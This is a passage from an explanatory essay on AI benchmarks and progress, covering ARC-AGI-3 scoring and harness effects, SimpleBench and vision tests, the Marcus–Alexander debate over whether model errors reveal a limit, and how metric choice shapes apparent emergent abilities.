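with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth only one fifteenth of the total.

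A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people, would score about 7%. The models tested at launch must usually have failed the first level or needed far more moves than people. A score of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that a model won one game in 200.

| Released or tested | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
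| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. The human-level action count is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, which was even stricter.

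The forum writer momom2 complained in *momom2's shortform* that this scoring guarantees a high human score and penalizes anything below it. The criticism of the 100% figure is fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the same rules, but Alberto says in his newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. Even against a 48% human baseline, the launch models scored about a hundred times lower than people, so the scoring did not create the gap.

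The lower baseline matters more for GPT-6 Astra. Its 62.7% comes from a partly private set of 55 games that are harder for people than the public ones, so the average tester would probably score below 48% on them. Against that baseline, Astra had passed the average tester in September, though it was still 37 points below human level on the official scale. The comparison is rough because the 48% is an estimate by OpenAI, which makes Astra.

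### Why a second harness gave 99.9%

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows it the screen, passes on its chosen action, and controls how much of the earlier game it can see. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward written notes, but not the private reasoning behind its earlier moves.

OpenAI's researchers found that two settings in the test harness had badly hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from the record of moves and its short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. When the researchers let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth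 as much text.

ARC Prize then added a second official condition, the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that each company builds for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both sets of results on the same games:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
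| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With its memory intact, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. On the Standard harness, it did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then wrote more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. This is his answer to the possible objection that the second harness is cheating. The foundation had already seen a benchmark-specific harness, from Duke University, raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but leave it at 0% on another. People had put their own strategy for certain games into that software.

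Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no such strategy. People who play the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because none of them gets a special interface. Mixing scores from the two is misleading, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

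With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. People are still much cheaper, at about $13 per game attempted before bonuses, compared with about $342 a game for the 99.9% run, which cost $18,817 in total.

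ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Companies could also train models on this type of game once its format was public. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks the results are consistent with Anthropic having trained the model on this type of game, but they can't show whether it did, and they don't cover Astra.

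### Trick questions and simple drawings

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of over 200 written questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. In an invented example, someone fills three open cups on a tray with water, turns the tray upside down and walks 20 steps. The question is how much water is left in the cups. The steps are irrelevant, and anyone who pictures the scene knows the cups are empty.

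Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best-known of the 13 models in the original comparison, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. The remaining gap of about seven points is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the nine people answered only some of the questions, so a few careful or careless people could have moved the human score by several points.

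Models that take pictures as input have failed even simpler tasks. *Vision language models are blind*, a 2024 paper by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, tested four leading models on seven tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap and counting how often two lines cross. The models averaged a little under 60%, and the best got roughly three quarters right. The researchers assumed that humans would score 100% but did not test any people.

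Alek Safar's ClockBench, from September 2025, does have a measured human baseline. It uses pictures of 180 analog clocks. People read about 89% of them correctly, and the best of 11 models read about 13%. These models were weak at judging exact positions in a picture, which is a different problem from learning a new rule. Both sets of scores are too old to show how the models of late 2026 would do.

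### Are the tests falling faster?

Within the ARC series, the time from release to the average person's score has shrunk sharply:

| Benchmark | Released | Average human score (%) | First score found above it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 64 (public evaluation set) | About 76% in December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 53 (estimate) | 54% by the end of 2025 | About 9 months |
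| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 48 (estimate, public games) | 62.7% in September 2026 | About 6 months |

The human and model scores come from different sets of items, so the times are approximate. Other benchmarks don't fit a steady trend. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE in 2019, within about 15 months of its release. They took longer on ARC-AGI-1, which was published later that year. In November 2025, about 15 months after SimpleBench's release, models still scored below its human baseline.

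ARC-AGI-1 also appeared about five years before models that reason at length, while ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 appeared after them, when companies were already improving the method quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may also have risen partly because they started unfairly low, since the early models played without access to their own reasoning. Nobody knows how Opus 4.6 would have scored at launch with the memory features that Astra had in September.

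### A fresh list of failures

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". SimpleBench's makers likewise wanted questions that would challenge the models of the time. Both teams chose what kind of test to build with current failures in mind, but neither collected items adversarially, by keeping them simply because one chosen model had failed them.

A new test that people pass and models fail shows that a weakness remains, but not how common weaknesses are. Suppose researchers think of 100 kinds of task that people find easy, and the best model fails 20. They publish tests of those 20, because a test that models already pass attracts little interest. Two years later, a new model fails only five of the 100, and researchers publish tests of those five. Both times, readers see new tests that people pass and models fail, although the number of failures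 has fallen by three quarters.

Selection also affects the human baseline. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135. A game needed at least two successful players to qualify, and the same players then supplied the baseline. New players would probably do slightly worse, because some games will have qualified on two lucky successes.

How hard designers have to search for such tests is more informative than whether they find one. People took about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation has given averages of 2.7 and 5 minutes. Successful attempts at an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of 8.1 minutes, and most attempts at the public games failed. The formats differ, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but the foundation has had to move towards tasks that people find less easy. It is considering how its next benchmarks could test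 open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

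## Do characteristic errors show a limit of the method, or an early stage?

Each generation of models has corrected many of the previous generation's errors and made others that few people would make. Gary Marcus thinks such errors come from the way language models work, so larger models of the same kind will keep making them. Scott Alexander thinks they may be normal for an early stage of a method that works.

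The argument for a limit has four steps:

1. The system makes errors that nobody with ability X makes.
2. So the system lacks X.
3. More training of the same kind cannot supply X.
4. So progress will stop short of human level.

In 2020, GPT-3 wrote that someone who drank cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it was now dead. Nobody who understands what juice does to people would write that, so GPT-3 doesn't understand it. If reading more text can't give a model that understanding, language models will never reason about everyday life as well as people do.

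The dispute is about whether further training could correct these errors. A newborn baby can't speak, but nobody concludes that it never will. Likewise, even if GPT-3 understood nothing about juice, we couldn't infer anything about its successors without a reason to think that the same kind of training couldn't produce that understanding.

### Marcus's case

In his June 2022 reply to Alexander, Marcus argued that the important question is whether later models fail in the same ways, and that it matters little whether they pass the particular prompts he and Ernest Davis had published. In 2020 the two had sorted GPT-3's failures into six kinds: errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, losing track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. Two years later some of the examples no longer caused errors, but he saw no model that had solved any of the six problems, and other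 researchers had reported similar faults.

Marcus thinks these failures have a common cause. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and in his view this doesn't give it a world model, a representation of how things affect each other that it can use to work out what would happen. Someone with a world model can see that a wide table will fit through a door if it is turned on its side, even if they have never read about one. Without a world model, a system's accuracy depends on how closely a question resembles its training text. More training text makes a right answer more likely, but the system stays unreliable because nobody can tell in advance which questions are too unfamiliar. Marcus expected that getting GPT-4 to fail might take three paragraphs instead of one.

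A corrected prompt doesn't refute this argument, since Marcus expects many prompts to be corrected. He made an exception for language models combined with symbolic systems, which work with explicit facts and rules, and gave Jurassic-X, from the company AI21, as an example. So he doesn't claim that machines can't reason.

The cause is harder to establish from the errors. In his 2025 response to Alexander's bet, Marcus cited the psychologist John R. Anderson's point that different mechanisms can produce the same answers, so a few answers reveal little about the mechanism. Marcus was arguing that five correct pictures don't prove a general ability, but the point applies equally to failures. A system with no world model and a system with a crude one could both get the juice question wrong, and more training might improve the crude one.

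His categories are also very broad. If one failure in physical reasoning shows that the problem remains, then no model or person will ever solve it. To test his claim, researchers need to compare how often models and people fail.

### Do people make such errors too?

Alexander replied that people who can reason also get easy questions wrong. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old girl, who scored 73%; GPT-3 scored 63%. He pointed out that young children reason less well than adults but aren't missing a part of the brain. He inferred that the ability to model the world may come in degrees.

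This comparison involves one child and apparently 15 questions. GPT-3's 63% matches Alexander's earlier retest, where his strictest marking gave the improved model 9.5 out of 15. The child's 73% would then be 11 out of 15, a lead of one and a half answers. With his most lenient marking, GPT-3 would have scored 11.5, or 77%, and beaten her. The questions were also ones that earlier models had failed, which made the test harder for GPT-3 than for a child.

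Equal scores wouldn't show that a child and a language model reason alike. A five-year-old may get the bathing suit question wrong because they don't know what lawyers wear in court, but GPT-3 got it wrong after training on a great deal of text about courts. Children also improve as their brains grow and they spend years handling objects, so their progress is weak evidence of what training on more text does for a language model.

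Alexander's other evidence included interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. Luria told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When he asked what colour the bears there were, the man said he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. Alexander concluded that people learn abstract reasoning partly from their culture. But the man also said he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear there. He may have been able to draw the conclusion but seen no reason to trust the premises. If so, his answer shows a difference between competence and performance.

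Alexander also predicted that people would do badly on Marcus's questions while dreaming, but he hadn't tested this. A dreamer who fails can still reason after waking up, but that doesn't show that GPT-3 could reason.

These examples make a strange error weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. They don't show that more training would give GPT-3 an ability it lacked.

### Can more training supply what is missing?

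Alexander imagined a test of every reasoning problem one might ask a person, and supposed that GPT-2 scores 20% on it and GPT-3 scores 40%. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, and Alexander thought Marcus hadn't named any kind of problem that later models could never solve. If so, it is unclear why scores should stop rising before 100%.

This is a good objection to treating a list of errors as proof of a barrier, but rising scores don't rule a barrier out. The table shows two possible futures that both begin with scores of 20% and 40%. In one, each new model fixes a quarter of the remaining failures. In the other, no model can exceed 60%, and each new one closes half the remaining gap to 60%.

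| Model | Score with no ceiling (%) | Score with a ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 40 | 40 |
| Third | 55 | 50 |
| Fourth | 66 | 55 |
| Fifth | 75 | 57.5 |

The first two scores are the same in both futures. The third differs by only five points, which could easily be noise on a small test. The difference becomes clear only with the fourth and fifth models.

Alexander also compared the networks' size with the brain's. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. He put the brain's equivalent at 100 trillion, which he called the irresponsible answer because nobody knows how to make the conversion. On that estimate, GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller than a brain and GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller, so their failures are weak evidence of what a brain-sized network would fail at. But the comparison doesn't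 show that a larger network would succeed.

His most ambitious suggestion was that shallow pattern matching may gradually become deep. A network that learns to predict text might first pick up simple patterns, then patterns among those patterns, until the deepest ones work as a model of the world. He gave three reasons:

- When one part of the brain is damaged, another can often take over its work, which suggests that much of the brain is general-purpose tissue that learns its job.
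- The roughly five million years between chimpanzees and humans seem long enough to enlarge a brain but too short to evolve a fundamentally new design.
- GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic, although nobody had designed it to.

The first two are analogies. Brains have some built-in structure, as Alexander acknowledged, and they develop in bodies that move around and get feedback from the world. Arithmetic is more direct evidence that new skills can appear without being designed, but learning arithmetic is far from learning a model of the world. Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on the whole idea. His main objection was that Marcus treated it as already refuted.

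The evidence from experiments on particular networks is mixed. DeBERTa solved nearly all of the Winograd schemas that BERT, a network of similar design, had failed, so that kind of network could gain an ability it had seemed to lack. But the image networks in Junkyung Kim's experiments still couldn't solve one same-or-different problem after a million examples. In at least one case, then, more training failed to supply an ability, though a list of errors alone could not have shown this.

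### What counts as the same kind of training?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned by predicting text. Developers have since added other kinds of training. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy says ChatGPT's voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best coding model can spend an hour reorganising a large program. He attributes the difference partly to training with verifiable rewards, where software can check whether an attempt succeeded, for example by running the code.

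If he is right, some of the progress since 2022 came from a new kind of training and not just from more text. Marcus could say this confirms his view that predicting text was not enough. Alexander could reply that the new models are still neural networks descended from GPT-3, without the symbolic parts Marcus recommends.

In 2022 Alexander gave probabilities for how developers would build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that most people would agree has general intelligence. He gave 90% to a descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave 66% to such a descendant without the symbolic additions that Marcus favours, and 40% to one with no further fundamental change at all. Since each forecast includes the next, they can be separated by subtraction:

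| The first AGI | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| Descends from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, with no fundamental change | 40% |
| Descends from it, with a fundamental change other than symbolic additions | 26% |
| Descends from it, with symbolic additions like those Marcus favours | 24% |
| Does not descend from it | 10% |

Alexander therefore thought AGI would more likely than not need some fundamental change. He and Marcus disagreed about whether the existing method could be enough, but neither was confident that it would be.

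### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) restates an older objection to predictions based on steady improvement. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described the "first-step fallacy" as the belief that work on AI moves along a continuous path to human-like intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

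Mitchell lists machines that people announced as first steps, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Dreyfus thought common sense was always the unexpected obstacle to further progress.

A monkey can get higher by climbing taller trees, but no tree reaches the moon. In the same way, progress can be real and still not lead to the goal. This is a possible answer to Alexander's question about why scores should stop rising.

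However, the comparison works only if language models are more like trees than early rockets. We know from physics that climbing a tree won't get anyone to the moon. We have no comparable theory of what it takes to build a mind, and Mitchell herself likens AI research to alchemy. She says it is still debated whether more layers and training data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental is missing. Her argument is therefore a reason to distrust confident predictions of success, but it doesn't show that the method has a limit.

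She does suggest what may be missing. Infants have basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other people, and nobody knew in 2021 how to give this to a machine. She also cites evidence that human thought depends on the body, such as close links between the brain's systems for thinking and those for sensing and moving. If all intelligence needs a body, text can't be enough. But the evidence comes from people, so it can't show whether a machine could acquire the same abilities another way.

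### A photograph and a list of missing knowledge

In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (October 2012), Karpathy tried to judge how far AI had to go by listing what it lacked. He discussed a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his toe on a scale while another man weighs himself. Pete Souza took the picture in August 2010 in a locker room at the University of Texas, and the man on the scale was Marvin Nicholson, the president's trip director (Eversberg, 2024, *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*).

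To get the joke, Karpathy wrote, a viewer has to combine many pieces of knowledge:

- Some of the people in the picture are reflections in mirrors.
- The few white pixels under the man are a scale, and Obama's foot is resting on it.
- A scale measures force, so Obama's foot will raise the reading.
- The man can't see behind him and probably can't feel the push.
- People are sensitive about their weight, so the reading will confuse him.
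- The people in the background are laughing because they expect this.
- A president is an unlikely person to play such a trick.

Benchmarks at the time tested whether a system could name an object or draw a box around it. Karpathy couldn't see how anyone would collect the data to teach a computer how a scale works. He doubted that more data and better training tricks would be enough, and thought computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world. On his website, he summed up the post as a depressing look at the field for people who thought AI was close.

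The list explains well what the picture requires, but it is a poor guide to how long the work would take. A single method may supply several of the seven missing pieces, so they may not be seven separate research problems. People write a great deal about scales, embarrassment and practical jokes, so a network trained on text can learn about all three. Karpathy had mentioned text only as a "maybe" when he described the data that optimists wanted to use.

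For some years, the errors would have supported Karpathy's pessimism. *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2014) reported that his own captioning system often got the gist of a scene but sometimes got details wrong. The system described one picture as a woman in a bikini jumping over a hurdle, possibly because a volleyball net looked like one. The researchers suspected that the model had learned sentence templates and filled them in from textures in the picture. *Just how close are we to solving vision?* (2016) also reported a correct gist with wrong details, and called the mistakes "completely ridiculous to humans".

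Later systems drew on text much more. The lecture slides *Flamingo* (Azerbayev, 2023) use Karpathy's photograph to explain the purpose of Flamingo, a model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. DeepMind trained new layers to connect a network trained on pictures to a language model with 70 billion parameters. The training data for these layers included web pages with pictures, 1.8 billion captioned items and 27 million short captioned videos. Such a model can learn about scales and presidents from text, without a body.

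If a later model explained the photograph correctly, that would be weak evidence that it could understand such scenes. Karpathy's post explains the joke in full and has been online since 2012, so the model's training data may have included the answer. A better test would use new photographs in which one person doesn't know what another is doing.

Some of what Karpathy listed may also have been harder to learn from text than the rest. Seeing that a foot is on a scale requires judging positions precisely, as reading a clock does, and the models tested on ClockBench in September 2025 still misread most of the clocks.

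Karpathy later became more hopeful. In an October 2025 interview quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he called the remaining problems difficult but "surmountable" and guessed that AGI was about a decade away. He based the guess on intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's predictions, not on a list of what was missing.

### Does a limit of one method stop progress?

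Even if a method can't produce a particular ability, researchers can change the method. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) describes how Dreyfus, who began criticising the field in the early 1960s, saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving. He thought some of these tasks might need a different type of computer.

This holds up well as a judgement of the programs of his time. Mitchell recounts how funding and enthusiasm collapsed in the 1970s, and how programs built from hand-written rules later failed to cope with new situations. But deep neural networks have since made large advances in translation, game playing and image recognition, three of the areas Dreyfus had listed. They also ran on digital computers, though much faster ones, so the limit lay in the earlier programs and the available computing power.

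A system may also reach human-level results without the ability people use. As Alexander recalled, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue beat the best players but couldn't play checkers. A language model might likewise match people at many jobs without a world model.

This reply works less well for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar situations. Chess has fixed rules, and a program can search through millions of positions. A household robot or a doctor's assistant will encounter cases that nobody described in advance, and Marcus expects a system without a world model to fail in them. His argument is therefore better support for a limit on what people can safely leave to such systems than for a limit on their test scores.

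### The dated predictions

Both men made predictions with a deadline. The table gives their status in October 2026.

| Made by | Prediction | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, June 2022 | He and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting full access to GPT-4 | GPT-4's release, in March 2023 | Probably right, but there was no bet to settle |
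| Alexander, June 2022 (97%) | A language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | Before 2030 | Right on test scores; the terms also need Marcus to agree |
| Alexander, June 2022 (66%) | Such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old | Before 2030 | Open |
| Marcus, July 2025 | Clear failures of compositionality in pictures will still be easy to find | End of 2027 | Open |

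Marcus offered to bet on his GPT-4 prediction, assuming that GPT-4 would have basically the same design as GPT-3 with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected plenty of failures. Later results suggest they were both right. OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out after GPT-4, scored half as well as people on SimpleBench's questions about space, time and social situations.

Because both men expected GPT-4 to fail, its failures are weak evidence for one view over the other. If someone considers the two views equally likely, and the chance of finding many failures is 99% if the method has a limit and 95% if it is at an early stage, finding them raises the probability of a limit only from 50% to 51%.

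Alexander's 66% prediction is more useful, but it sets two standards, since a model could beat a ten-year-old on average and still make embarrassing errors. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored within about seven points of adults on SimpleBench, so Alexander looks likely to be right about the comparison with a child. Whether the remaining errors count as "few" depends on who chooses the questions.

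The prediction for 2027 has a similar difficulty. Marcus attributes such failures to limits inherent in language models, but even if he can still find them easily at the end of 2027, they might have another cause, such as too few training pictures of five-legged dogs. It would count heavily against him if failures had become hard to find by then, because he has said that this should happen only when AGI has arrived.

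Nobody can yet judge Alexander's forecasts about the design of the first AGI. ARC Prize, for one, did not claim that GPT-6 Astra had general intelligence.

### What would separate the two views?

New lists of failures and corrections won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect both. The two views differ more in what they predict for these measurements:

| Measurement | If the method has a limit | If the errors are an early stage |
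|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on fresh items of the same difficulty, over several generations of models | Levels off above the human rate | Falls to the human rate or lower |
| Effect of training on one kind of failure | Helps mainly with that kind | Helps with related kinds too |
| Accuracy as questions become less familiar | Falls much faster than people's | Falls about as fast as people's |
| Effect of removing symbolic tools from a system that uses them | Most of the old failures return | Most of the improvement remains |

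The failure rate is the most direct way to tell a limit from an early stage, but measuring it takes many items and several generations of models, because it follows a similar curve at first in both cases. A plateau would also need checking, because a flawed answer key can stop scores from rising even when the model has no such limit.

Marcus complains that AI is full of Band-Aid solutions that work for one problem and not the next. One way to test this is to train a model on one kind of failure and see whether it improves on others. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS-style sentences, it improved on only some of the sentence types they had left out, so the result doesn't clearly point to either a limit of the method or an early stage. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the benefits spread further as models improve.

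Researchers could test models on unfamiliar questions by describing the same physical problem with ordinary objects and with invented ones. A question about getting a table through a doorway might become one about getting a "blick" through a "dax", with the size and shape of each stated. People would probably find the second version somewhat harder. If a model's accuracy fell much further than theirs, it would be relying more on familiar wording than on the relations between the objects.

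Removing tools works as a test only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as symbolic. A calculator follows explicit rules, but people use calculators too, and needing one for long sums doesn't mean a person lacks a model of the world. Removing a program that tracks where objects are would be a better test, because tracking objects is one of the abilities Marcus says language models lack.

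## How do scores rise over time and with larger models?

How testers measure progress partly determines whether scores seem to level off or jump. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so gains must shrink as systems near the maximum, even if each new system makes half as many errors as the last. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors and adds five points, while going from 98% to 99% also halves them but adds only one.

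The blogger srconstantin cited shrinking gains in accuracy as evidence that progress in image recognition was slowing, but later withdrew the claim. The correction measured progress by the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises by the same amount every time the error rate halves. On that measure, scores on ImageNet and at least five of six other image benchmarks kept improving, some of them in a nearly straight line.

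The winners of the ImageNet contest illustrate the difference:

| Year | Top-5 error (%) | Points of accuracy gained since the row above | Share of errors removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.4 | | |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 1.3 | 37% (over two years) |

Accuracy rose less in 2015 than in either of the two previous years, but the share of errors removed was larger. After 2015, progress slowed on both measures. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the slowdown.

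The choice of metric also affects how large a breakthrough appears. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured how far AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was ahead of the earlier trend. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, or about four years of progress at the old rate. Since only one year had passed, AlexNet was about three years ahead. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, it was four years ahead, and by the reciprocal (one divided by the error rate), six. All three figures are based on a trend from only two contests.

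A logarithmic scale is usually the better guide to the pace of progress, but it can mislead people affected by the errors. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the error rate, as does going from 98% to 99%, but on 10,000 photographs the first removes 500 errors and the second removes 100.

### One wrong step spoils the answer

Steady improvement can look like a jump when a test gives credit only for a complete answer. Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$:

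| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on whole answers | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If each answer takes ten steps, a model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 accuracy per step still gets almost nine in ten answers wrong. Improving further to 0.99 raises its score from 11% to 90%. On a test of 100 questions, the model with 0.50 accuracy per step would most likely score zero, and a tester might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all, although it gets half the steps right.

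### Do abilities appear suddenly?

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about larger language models. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Researchers had found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as they add parameters, data and computing power, but scores on particular tasks can follow a very different pattern.

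*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, models with 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

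Wei and his co-authors discuss WiC, a word-meaning test on which GPT-3 scored no better than chance in 2020. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that GPT-3's design might be to blame, since it reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training computation, so the apparent design limit went away with more scale. Wei and his colleagues concluded that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

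Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Their model starts from the smooth fall in loss. If a model has $N$ parameters, they suppose that it gets each token (a piece of text, such as one digit) right with probability

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative, so $p$ rises gradually towards 1 as the model grows. A test that requires all $L$ tokens to be right then gives an accuracy of about $p(N)^L$, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The average number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p(N))$, falls gradually over the same range.

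Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, since a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. If a wrong option stays at 40%, raising the right one from 20% to 39% earns no credit, but raising it to 41% earns full credit.

Researchers tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also added more test questions, and even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

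They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many contributors. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

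The arithmetic result is the most convincing because only the scoring changed. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can hide gradual progress, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved with model size even while the usual score stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because it did not predict the size at which the score would start to rise. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei still held that extrapolating from smaller models does not easily predict emergence.

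Users often care about the strict metric, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, but the gradual metric is more useful for anyone who wants early warning that a model is developing the ability.

### Some jumps survive a change of metric

Later experiments found jumps that remain even with a smoother score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in both languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

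The turning point remained when the researchers also plotted the probability of the right answer and the Brier score for the two exams. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained on more text could match a larger one. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text they used and how they split it into tokens.

Chance in the training process is another cause. Developers usually train one model of each size, starting from random weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Those of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they fell into two groups, those that could do it and those that mostly couldn't,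 with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group, and that probability rose gradually with size. Suppose it rises from 30% to 70% between two sizes. The average score over many models goes up smoothly, but for someone who trains one model of each size, the most likely result is a failure followed by a success, which they would report as a jump. The jump between those two models is real, but the size at which it happens depends partly on chance.

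Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, each with a different random last layer, and trained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all scored around chance or higher. Much of the jump thus came from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is far less impressive than learning the material the exam tests.

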